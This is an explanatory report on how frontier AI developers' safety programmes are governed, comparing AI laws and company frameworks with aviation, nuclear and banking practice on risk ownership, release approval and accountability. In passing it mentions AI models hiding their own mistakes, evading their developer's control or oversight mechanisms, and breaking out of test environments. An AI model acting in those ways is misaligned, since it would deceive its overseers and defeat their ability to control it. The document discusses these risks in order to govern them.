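# Governance of AI safety programmes: ownership, audits, incident reporting and rollback

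## What a safety programme does and the standards it is measured against

An AI developer's safety programme consists of the people, rules and routines that keep the risks of its models within limits the company has set. It includes the staff who test a model before release, the policy on which test results should stop a release, the security around the model's files, the monitoring of customers' use, and the arrangements for reporting incidents and taking a model out of service. Governance means the arrangements that hold such a programme to account. Airlines, nuclear plants and chemical works have run comparable programmes for decades, under standards that regulators enforce. AI developers published their first safety policies of this kind in 2023, and the first laws aimed at them began to apply in 2025 and 2026.

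In April 2026 the American company Anthropic released its model Mythos to a restricted group of users. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of rules for advanced AI by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own across major operating systems. Such a list can help defenders patch the flaws or attackers break in. The release raises four questions. Which named person is accountable if the judgement that it was safe enough turns out to be wrong? Who checks the company's account of the risks, and does anyone check again when the model changes? Who is told, inside and outside the company, when something goes wrong? How does the company withdraw the model from users?

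The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for national security risks, already had an agreement with Anthropic to evaluate models before release. After Mythos appeared, the White House briefly considered a government review before release for the most capable systems, but the executive order that followed in June set up only a voluntary scheme. Then, on 12 June, the government issued an export control directive that blocked access to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, for anyone who was not a US citizen. A company can obey an order like that only if it has already built a way to identify its users and cut some of them off.

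### Basic concepts

Anthropic is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Before a release, its staff run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. One evaluation might test whether the model can write a working attack on a known software flaw, and another whether it hides its own mistakes. Success at a dangerous task shows that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks it, because the same model may succeed with better instructions or more tools.

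A safeguard is a measure that keeps a dangerous ability from doing harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, run filters that screen questions and answers, limit access, and protect the models' weights (their learned numerical parameters) from theft. The restricted release of Mythos was a safeguard that limited access.

A safety framework is the published document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks and decides on release. Most frameworks set thresholds that determine which safeguards a model needs. If evaluations show that a model can, for example, give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, the developer must have specified safeguards in place before it releases the model, and sometimes before it continues training. A framework applies to every model the company makes, whereas a system card, sometimes called a model card, reports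 the evaluations the developer ran on a single model, their results and the safeguards it applied.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, often before release. Employees may use a new model to write code or run experiments on the company's own computers before anything about it has been published. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), treats a model as deployed once its developer lets outsiders use, change or copy it, or build it into their own software. Giving the model to an outside tester does not count, and neither does a company's own use. The law therefore separately requires the largest developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the mechanisms meant to oversee it.

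### From voluntary frameworks to law

The first frameworks were company policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. Also that May, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international AI summit in Seoul. They promised to publish a framework, to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. CSIS counts 20 signatories and ranks the commitments among the lightest of the nine sets of rules it compares. Each company chose its own thresholds, and no one had the power to penalise a company that ignored them.

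California's first attempt to legislate went much further. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and imposed duties on computing providers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned an expert report, which was published in June 2025 and emphasised transparency. Newsom signed the resulting law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes, and has been in force since 1 January 2026.

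SB 53 now requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The legislature wrote in its findings that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. Brookings likewise observes that much of the law codifies what large companies already claimed to do. A developer still picks its own thresholds, but once it has published them, breaking them is a breach of the law.

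A developer's duties under the Act depend on its revenue and the amount of computation used to train its models. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer and must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. Only large frontier developers, those whose revenue together with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must have a framework.

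The Act also addresses only a narrow range of harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A single death caused by a chatbot's medical advice falls outside this definition, even if the developer was careless. Developers' safety programmes commonly cover such harms too, but the Act does not require them to.

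New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter law and ended up close to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison of the two statutes by the law firm Cooley, the amendment removed the requirement for a yearly independent audit, dedicated protection for employees who raise concerns, and a ban on deploying any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The thresholds for computing power and revenue now match California's.

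The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from California's law in some ways. It requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic in its framework, while California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" them. It covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. It also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write further rules, a power for which Cooley finds no equivalent in California.

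Illinois became the third state to enact an AI safety law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The Act requires large AI companies to have risk frameworks. ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reported that it also requires yearly independent audits, a requirement New York had dropped a few months earlier.

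In the European Union, frameworks grew out of a general statute, the AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act imposes duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and heavier ones on providers of models that carry "systemic risk". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how to meet these duties. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), which announced the final version on 10 July 2025. The safety and security chapter, one of three, applies only to providers of the most advanced models, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

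Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign. The European Commission promises to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code, so they don't have to justify their own methods. The first signatories, which MLex (2025) listed on 1 August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and xAI. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as ITPro reported.

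The Act's duties have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) finds it difficult to predict how the AI Office will use its new powers. The office says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and it may use its formal powers if a dialogue leaves its concerns unresolved. These include fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation, and in New York it is $1 million for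 a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The EU's rules also cover more models and more kinds of risk. As adopted, the AI Act presumes systemic risk in a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can designate smaller models too. According to CSIS, the European rules include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which none of the American state laws treats as catastrophic.

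No US federal statute does the same job, and the state laws may not last in their present form. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill that would override state laws for three years. By late September, Congress was unlikely to act on the dangers of AI before the November elections, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). California may tighten its rules. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations by mid-November on mandatory independent verification and on kill switches, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026).

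### The safety management system

A written framework does not guarantee that people follow it or that following it keeps the risk down. Older industries address both problems with a safety management system, which is an organisation-wide set of duties and routines for finding hazards, limiting risk, checking the results and correcting faults. The best-known version comes from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel. ICAO's Annex 19, which has applied since 2013, requires member states to make airlines and other operators run such a system. The system's four components are policy, risk management, assurance and promotion.

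Suppose an airline flies to a rainy airport with a short runway. Some of its aircraft come in too fast or too high, which pilots call an unstable approach. An aircraft that lands this way may run off the far end of the runway.

Before anyone has noticed a problem, the airline's accountable executive signs a policy that sets safety objectives and assigns responsibilities. This executive is the one senior person who answers for the whole safety system and controls its money and staff. The policy also protects pilots who report their own errors. Without that protection, the airline might hear about a bad approach only if the aircraft left the runway. The policy component also includes an emergency plan, which the airline coordinates with the airport.

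Risk management begins when analysts see the pattern in pilots' reports and in data from flight recorders. They estimate how likely an overrun is and how bad it would be. ICAO's safety management manual offers a sample grid with five grades of likelihood and five of severity. If the analysts judge the likelihood "remote" and the severity "hazardous", the grid puts an overrun in a middle band, where the airline may tolerate the risk provided it acts to reduce it. So the airline requires crews to break off a landing, climb away and try again if the aircraft is not at the right speed and height by the time it is 1,000 feet above the runway. The airline also forbids landings there when the runway is wet and the wind is from behind.

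Assurance means checking whether the rule works. Each month, the airline counts unstable approaches and how many of them crews continued to a landing. In a study published in 2017, the Flight Safety Foundation found that crews broke off only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches, although airlines commonly had rules requiring them to do so. An airline that checked only whether it had a rule would have missed this. Assurance also covers changes. If the airline brings in a new aircraft type that needs more runway, it has to repeat the assessment.

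Promotion covers training and communication. Crews practise breaking off a landing in the simulator, and the airline tells them what it learned from the data, including cases where a colleague's report led to a change. Better-informed crews report more, and the airline uses those reports in the next round of risk management.

SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must address, and most of them fit this scheme. Internal governance falls under policy. Thresholds, mitigations and the review before deployment fall under risk management, and outside assessment and framework updates fall under assurance. None of the topics covers promotion, which includes staff training, although the Act does protect employees who disclose dangers.

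### The same cycle in chemical plants and nuclear power

The US process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, dates from 1992. Congress had ordered it two years earlier, after disasters including the 1989 explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, which killed 23 workers. An employer must first record what is known about the chemicals and equipment, then analyse what could go wrong. The employer bases operating procedures, training and maintenance on that analysis. Reviews of proposed changes, incident investigations and compliance audits then show where the analysis was wrong or where the plant no longer follows it. The cycle is the same as the airline's, except that the rule has no section on leadership or on a senior person who answers for the whole programme.

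The rule covers a plant that holds at least a set quantity of a hazardous chemical, for instance 1,500 pounds of chlorine or 10,000 pounds of a flammable gas. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the American AI laws is also an easily measured proxy for danger. It is a worse proxy than chemical weight because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computing, whereas a pound of chlorine is as poisonous as it was in 1992. SB 53 allows for this by requiring California's Department of Technology to reconsider the definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027.

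Nuclear standards put more weight on the organisation itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Leadership and Management for Safety* (2016) contains 14 requirements. Several concern senior managers, who must build safety into the same management system that handles cost, production and security, so that none of these takes priority over safety. Others require the operator to foster a culture for safety and assess it regularly. Operators must also match the effort to the hazard, which the agency calls a graded approach. In the United States, Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50 adds 18 criteria for quality assurance at reactors, including one that requires the people who check the work to have enough independence from cost and schedule.

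### What ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework carry over to AI

The first of SB 53's ten topics is how a developer incorporates national and international standards. Two general standards exist for managing AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system and has the same basic structure as their standards for quality and information security. To meet it, a company must define its policy and roles, assess and treat risks, carry out internal audits, have top management review the results, and correct what fails. The main addition for AI is an impact assessment, in which the company considers how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. An annex lists 38 controls, covering areas such as data and suppliers, and a company may omit any of them if it records why. An outside body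 can certify that the management system meets the standard.

The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2023, is voluntary guidance and offers no certification. Its four functions are Govern (policies, roles and culture), Map (establishing what a system is for and whom it could harm), Measure (testing and tracking the risks) and Manage (deciding what to do about the risks and following up). The table sets the five documents side by side, though they correspond only approximately.

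| Component | Annex 19 | 29 CFR 1910.119 | IAEA standard | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Commitment, accountabilities, emergency planning | Emergency planning; nothing on leadership | Duties of senior managers, goals, resources | Leadership, policy, roles | Govern |
| Risk management | Hazard identification, assessment, mitigation | Hazard analysis, operating procedures | Graded approach; safety assessment has its own standard | Risk and impact assessment, treatment | Map, Measure, Manage |
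| Assurance | Monitoring, control of changes, improvement | Change reviews, investigations, audits | Measurement, assessment, improvement | Internal audit, management review, correction | Tracking of risks under Measure and Manage |
| Promotion | Training, communication | Training, employee participation | Culture for safety | Competence, awareness, communication | Training and culture under Govern |

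Both AI documents prescribe processes and leave the level of acceptable risk to the user. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to set its own criteria for separating acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. NIST says its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Two developers could follow the same standard faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same model because one accepts more risk. A certificate would show an outsider that each has a working procedure, but not which of them had set the right limit on risk.

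The state laws share this feature. New York's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk would have set a vague outer limit, but the amendment removed it. Moses objects that California law sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank generally wary of regulation, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, presents SB 53 similarly, as a way to produce the evidence that later, firmer policies will need. This argument is persuasive while nobody can measure the risk well, but the approach leaves companies to decide, for now, how much risk the public runs.

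Aviation and nuclear management standards do not set an acceptable level of risk either, but other documents in those industries do. Under certification guidance for large aircraft, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. One of the safety goals the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986 is that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. Frontier AI relies instead on the thresholds each developer sets in its own framework.

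## Who owns each risk and who signs off a release

A frontier developer's own staff judge whether a model has reached one of the company's thresholds and whether the safeguards are good enough for release. This judgement involves four kinds of job, which companies often don't keep separate.

Suppose a new model may be able to break into well-defended computer systems. Some staff test that ability, and others build filters to block harmful requests. A risk owner is the named person answerable for keeping one risk within its limit, in this case the use of the model for cyberattacks. Advisers, such as a safety committee or an outside specialist, examine the evidence and say whether it convinces them. An approver decides whether to release the model with the remaining risk.

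If nobody has separated these jobs, the testers may think they are only supplying data while the approver assumes the testers would have objected to anything dangerous, so each leaves the judgement to the other. Naming an owner for the risk prevents this, provided the owner can assign engineers and computing time without asking a colleague each time. Otherwise, the owner cannot keep the risk within its limit.

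Risk owners answer to the accountable executive for their parts of the safety system. California's SB 53 does not require a developer to name a person for either role.

### The three lines

Banks and many other large companies divide these jobs into three lines. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, published the best-known account in 2013 and revised it in 2020. The first line is the managers who make the product and manage its risks, which in an AI company means the heads of research and product teams. The second line is risk and compliance specialists, who advise and monitor those managers and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether both groups do what they claim and reports to the board. Risk owners are usually first-line managers, because only they can change the activity that creates the risk.

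One person should not hold posts in two lines, because people cannot be relied on to check their own work. At Barings, a London bank, Nick Leeson ran both the Singapore trading floor and the office that settled its trades. Settlement staff normally confirm each trade independently, but Leeson controlled them, so he could hide losses in an error account. In 1994 the bank's internal auditors recommended splitting the two jobs, but managers did not. Barings collapsed in February 1995 with losses of about £827 million. Similarly, a head of research who has promised a launch date should not chair the review of whether the model is safe, and an auditor who helped design the tests should not certify them.

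The European Union's Code of Practice adapts the three lines to AI. A signatory meets the Code's measure on responsibilities if it assigns four roles in proportion to the systemic risks. Executives who run research or product development own the risks, a board committee oversees them, another executive such as a chief risk officer monitors them, and a party such as the head of internal audit provides assurance. The monitoring executive must not also run research or product development.

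Separate teams for risk, compliance and audit do not guarantee that anyone will challenge a bad decision. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the banks' three lines of defence had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Staff in those teams had lacked the status to challenge the staff who brought in revenue. An AI company could have the same problem if its safety reviewers are junior to the researchers whose models they review.

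### One release decision from test to record

OpenAI's 2026 release of its Astra model shows how these jobs fit together. The rules come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds in each area. A model with "High" ability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" ability also needs them during development.

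Before a release, OpenAI first runs automated tests and compares the scores with levels it chose in advance. To get as much as they can out of the model, testers use a version that almost never refuses a request and give it the best tools available. They still treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

In early August 2026 these tests showed large gains in Astra's hacking ability. On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model at that level, equipped with tools, could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help.

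Staff then write a Capabilities Report, which sets out the test results and anything that affects how to read them. If the model is over a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, evidence of how well those protections work, and an estimate of the risk that remains.

Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI whose job is to challenge the reports. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study, such as tests by human experts. In Astra's case, OpenAI ran more evaluations for several weeks and concluded on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains. On safeguards, the group can recommend release, ask for more evidence that they work, or find them inadequate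 and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. It may consult outside experts but does not have to. Under the framework, the group should also make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, which gives it a reason to prefer attaching conditions to a release over refusing it.

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates decides whether to release a model and accepts the remaining risk for the company. OpenAI calls this role Leadership. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's *Safety overview* describes stronger protections against harmful cyber activity and stricter internal isolation of the model.

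Finally, someone has to record the release decision. OpenAI promises to document the reports, the group's decision and its reasoning, and to publish its reasons for releasing major models. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, also requires the company to record why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might stop holding. For example, if the case for releasing a model depends on its filters, the record could list a reliable way around them as such a condition. Anyone who later finds one would know that the company has to decide again. Neither document commits OpenAI to recording dissent within the Safety Advisory Group, although an investigator would want to know whether a member had warned against the release.

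Astra also exposed a weakness in the process, because OpenAI was still working out its Critical standard for safeguards when the evidence about the model arrived. The framework required the company to halt further development of any model that reached the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet that standard. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

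OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. Some Astra training and testing met newly written security requirements, while a significant number of other workloads stayed paused. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was therefore writing the conditions for resuming work while it waited to resume, a pressure that a standard written in advance would have avoided.

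### Who decides at each company

Anthropic gives one person an unusually detailed job. The company has had a Responsible Scaling Officer since the first version of its policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes. Version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and lists six duties. The officer:

- proposes updates to the policy as needed;
- approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments;
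- reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy;
- oversees how the company carries out the policy, including whether it allocates sufficient resources;
- receives and deals with reports that the company may have broken the policy;
- makes judgement calls on what the policy means and how it applies.

The officer and the chief executive also jointly make the most important decision, which is whether Anthropic's risk assessment is adequate and its plans for development and deployment can go ahead. Anthropic publishes this assessment every three to six months in a Risk Report, which covers the dangers of its models and the measures against them. Internal experts draft the report, and colleagues look for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the officer receive the draft together with that criticism. After deciding, they send their decision,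 the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with its own powers over the company, so internal critics can expect their comments to reach people above the chief executive.

"The CEO and RSO will make the ultimate determination" most naturally means that both must agree, so either can block a release. Anthropic does not specify in the policy what happens if they disagree, who appoints the RSO, or who can dismiss the RSO. The rules on appointment and dismissal would determine how effective the RSO's veto is against a determined chief executive.

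The six duties also mix the lines. The officer approves deployments, which is a job for someone who runs the risk or answers for it, but also receives reports of violations, which is a job for someone who monitors that person. If an employee believes the officer approved a model in breach of the policy, the officer is not the right person to investigate, so Anthropic provides other recipients, including a board member for complaints about the officer. The choice of person can mix the lines further. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Someone who holds both jobs knows the models very well but has a stake in their success, and could not fill the independent monitoring role that the EU's Code describes.

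OpenAI keeps advice and approval further apart, but gives its advisers no veto. The chief executive or a designee appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and also appoints its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", and Leadership can make decisions without its participation. Rejecting the group's advice would at least leave a record, but if the chief executive decides before the group has advised, there is no recommendation to compare with the decision. The board can reverse the decision.

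In August 2026, there was a public dispute over who owned each risk at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July and had split the work among senior staff in existing teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

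The two accounts agree that different people lead on different risks. This is close to what risk managers recommend, since a cybersecurity specialist can answer for cyber risk better than a generalist can. Constantin objects that no single team now oversees all the risks together. The objection is reasonable because the risks interact. OpenAI's framework warns that a model able to break out of its test environment could undermine the company's ability to track and control every other risk. Someone must be accountable for such combinations, and under the structure OpenAI described, that person appears to be Jain.

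The chief executive, not Jain, decides on deployment under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *Frontier Governance Framework* refers readers to that document for details of who decides. It assigns legal responsibility to companies: OpenAI OpCo LLC for compliance with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance with the EU's Code.

OpenAI's senior leaders must approve a release, but less senior staff can stop work in an emergency. Under the monitoring rules the company described in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an urgent alert to its safety, security and research teams. The company expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

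Google DeepMind relies on committees. According to Google (2026), a Launch Review forum within Google DeepMind approves model releases, and other reviews cover the many applications that use the models. An AGI Futures Council, whose members come from Google's senior management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet, complements those reviews. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a governance section to version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement. A forum can bring several kinds of expertise to a decision, but its members can blame one another if the decision proves wrong.

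Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its safety framework, names two responsible officers. The Director of Alignment and Risk carries out risk assessments and prepares the published reports. The Chief AI Officer supervises the director and must provide enough people, money and computing power for the work. Together they decide how dangerous a model is before safeguards are applied. The framework is less clear about who approves deployment. One passage allows either officer to approve it, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. If the director approved a model alone, employees could not tell from the framework whether the approval was valid.

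Meta also describes its arrangements as "Lines of Defense", with a separate governance team that periodically reviews how the company manages risk. But Alexandr Wang, the Chief AI Officer, heads the division that builds Meta's models, and the strongest challenge before a release would have to come from a director who reports to him.

Microsoft's framework of February 2025 requires staff to make a written case for release, arguing that safeguards have reduced the model's risk to a low or medium level and that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executives responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme, or their delegates, then make the final decision. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, came closest to giving each risk an owner. In its framework of August 2025, it said it intended to designate one for each of several areas, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss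 of control, but it did not name anyone.

### How the frameworks score against other industries

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, measured how far 12 companies' safety frameworks fall short of practice in industries like aviation, nuclear power and finance. It scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

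The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopts, for each criterion, the best practice found at any of the 12. It came to 51 per cent overall, almost three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 |
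| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% | 11 |

The widest gap is in governance, which covers who makes decisions, who advises and challenges them, and how boards and auditors check the results. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance practices from older industries, whereas methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI may still need to be invented. The risk analysis scores fit that explanation, since even the best practices of all 12 companies combined earned only 28 per cent. Developers can reasonably argue that nobody yet knows how to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, but this doesn't excuse them from naming a person who would be accountable for one.

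Yet the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0 per cent, and only Anthropic documented a similar post. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. The researchers also found that most frameworks did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Even passages on pausing development used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". Such wording leaves a company free to respond to surprises, but makes it hard for an outsider to show that anyone broke a commitment.

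These figures describe documents, and companies may behave better or worse than their documents suggest. A company may have a risk officer whom its framework never mentions, or give someone the title and ignore their advice. The researchers scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and they acknowledge that their scoring was partly subjective. They based their ideal on a risk management model that Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, had published with others earlier in 2025. A high score therefore means that a framework matches SaferAI's view of good practice, and other specialists might weight the criteria differently.

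Several of the documents are also out of date. Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. Google DeepMind and Meta have also replaced theirs, and Meta's new version includes a Director of Alignment and Risk, a role that overlaps with the one the researchers looked for. OpenAI added its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, then started to rewrite its older document. The individual scores for these companies no longer describe their current rules, but those rules have the kind of gaps the study found. For example, Meta's include two approval procedures, and Anthropic's don't address disagreements.

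### What a named person can stop, and what happens to them

The US Federal Aviation Administration's rule on safety management, 14 CFR Part 5, requires an airline's accountable executive to have final authority over its operations and control of its money and staff. The person responsible for safety can therefore cancel a route or ground a fleet without anyone else's approval. The airline must also specify which levels of management may accept a safety risk, so that a station manager cannot accept one that belongs with the chief executive. Part 5 sets no special penalty for the accountable executive. If the safety system fails, the agency usually acts against the airline, which it can fine or, in a serious case, stop from flying.

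British banking goes further in penalising named individuals. The Senior Managers Regime has applied to banks since March 2016. Regulators approve senior executives before they take up their posts, each executive has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map of how these fit together. If the bank breaks a rule in an executive's area, regulators can fine the executive or ban them from the industry, but only if they show that the executive failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Making a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail is a separate criminal offence, punishable by up to seven years in prison. The regime gives executives no power to stop anything beyond the authority their jobs already carry.

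In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its accounts to a new computer platform, and a large share of its 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, a British financial regulator, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not done enough to ensure that the supplier running the platform was ready, and had relied too readily on the supplier's own assurances. An AI executive could make the same mistake by approving a release on the strength of a summary, without asking how the testers reached their conclusions.

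Shipping regulation created a safety post with access to top management but little authority of its own. In March 1987 the British ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Managers ashore had earlier dismissed captains' requests for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed. The International Safety Management Code, mandatory for passenger ships since 1998, requires every shipping company to appoint a designated person ashore with direct access to the highest level of management. This person monitors each ship's safety and ensures that it gets enough resources and support from land.

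The Code gives the captain overriding authority over safety on board, but it does not authorise the designated person to hold a ship in port. Any personal penalty depends on the law of the country where the ship is registered. The designated person's role solves the captains' problem, because managers can no longer say that a warning never reached them, but they can still reject it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is more like the designated person than like an airline's accountable executive.

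### Scapegoats and empty titles

Large failures usually have many causes, but if a risk has one named owner, a company may find it convenient to blame that person. Abarca was the only individual regulators fined over TSB's failure, although many other people had worked on the project and the board had approved the launch. A company can also appoint a risk officer to reassure the public without giving that officer a budget, a veto or access to the board.

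HBOS, a British bank that had to be rescued in 2008, had both problems before the Senior Managers Regime existed. Paul Moore, its head of regulatory risk, later told Parliament he had warned colleagues that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of control. He lost his job in a reorganisation, and by his account his successor came from sales and had never managed risk. HBOS denied that he lost the job because of his warnings. After the collapse, the regulator fined and banned only one executive, Peter Cummings, who had run corporate lending. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards objected in 2013 that the main responsibility lay with the bank's chairman and two successive chief executives.

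When ownership is unclear, an organisation may find a scapegoat, as HBOS did, or nobody may answer at all. In 1990 a judge stopped the manslaughter case against the company that owned the Herald of Free Enterprise. English law required prosecutors to prove the offence against at least one person senior enough to represent the company, and they could not. Senior bankers offered the commission a similar defence, claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions.

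The Senior Managers Regime has two safeguards against scapegoating. Regulators judge executives on the steps they took, so a bad outcome alone is not enough for a penalty. The bank also remains liable, and TSB paid £48.65 million in fines, about 600 times as much as Abarca. In a Prudential Regulation Authority survey for a review published in 2020, about 95 per cent of firms reported that the regime had improved individual behaviour. However, firms have reason to tell their regulator that its rules work, and the figure does not show that banks now fail less often.

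In AI, the more immediate danger is a risk owner who has the title but no power. SB 53's penalties and the EU's fines fall on companies, so a risk owner who carelessly approves a model faces no personal penalty under either law. An owner who objects to a release may still be overruled or fired. To have real influence, the owner needs a written limit to defend, enough money and staff to stay within it, and protection from dismissal by the executive whose plans are under review. The company can still let its chief executive overrule the owner, as long as the decision and the reasons for it must be put in writing, so that investigators will know who accepted the risk if the model causes harm.

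## Boards and trusts that can overrule executives

A chief executive who overrules a risk owner or safety advisers still answers to a board of directors. Two developers also have a body whose members are supposed to put safety ahead of profit. OpenAI has a safety committee in the non-profit foundation that controls the company, and Anthropic has a trust that elects most of its directors.

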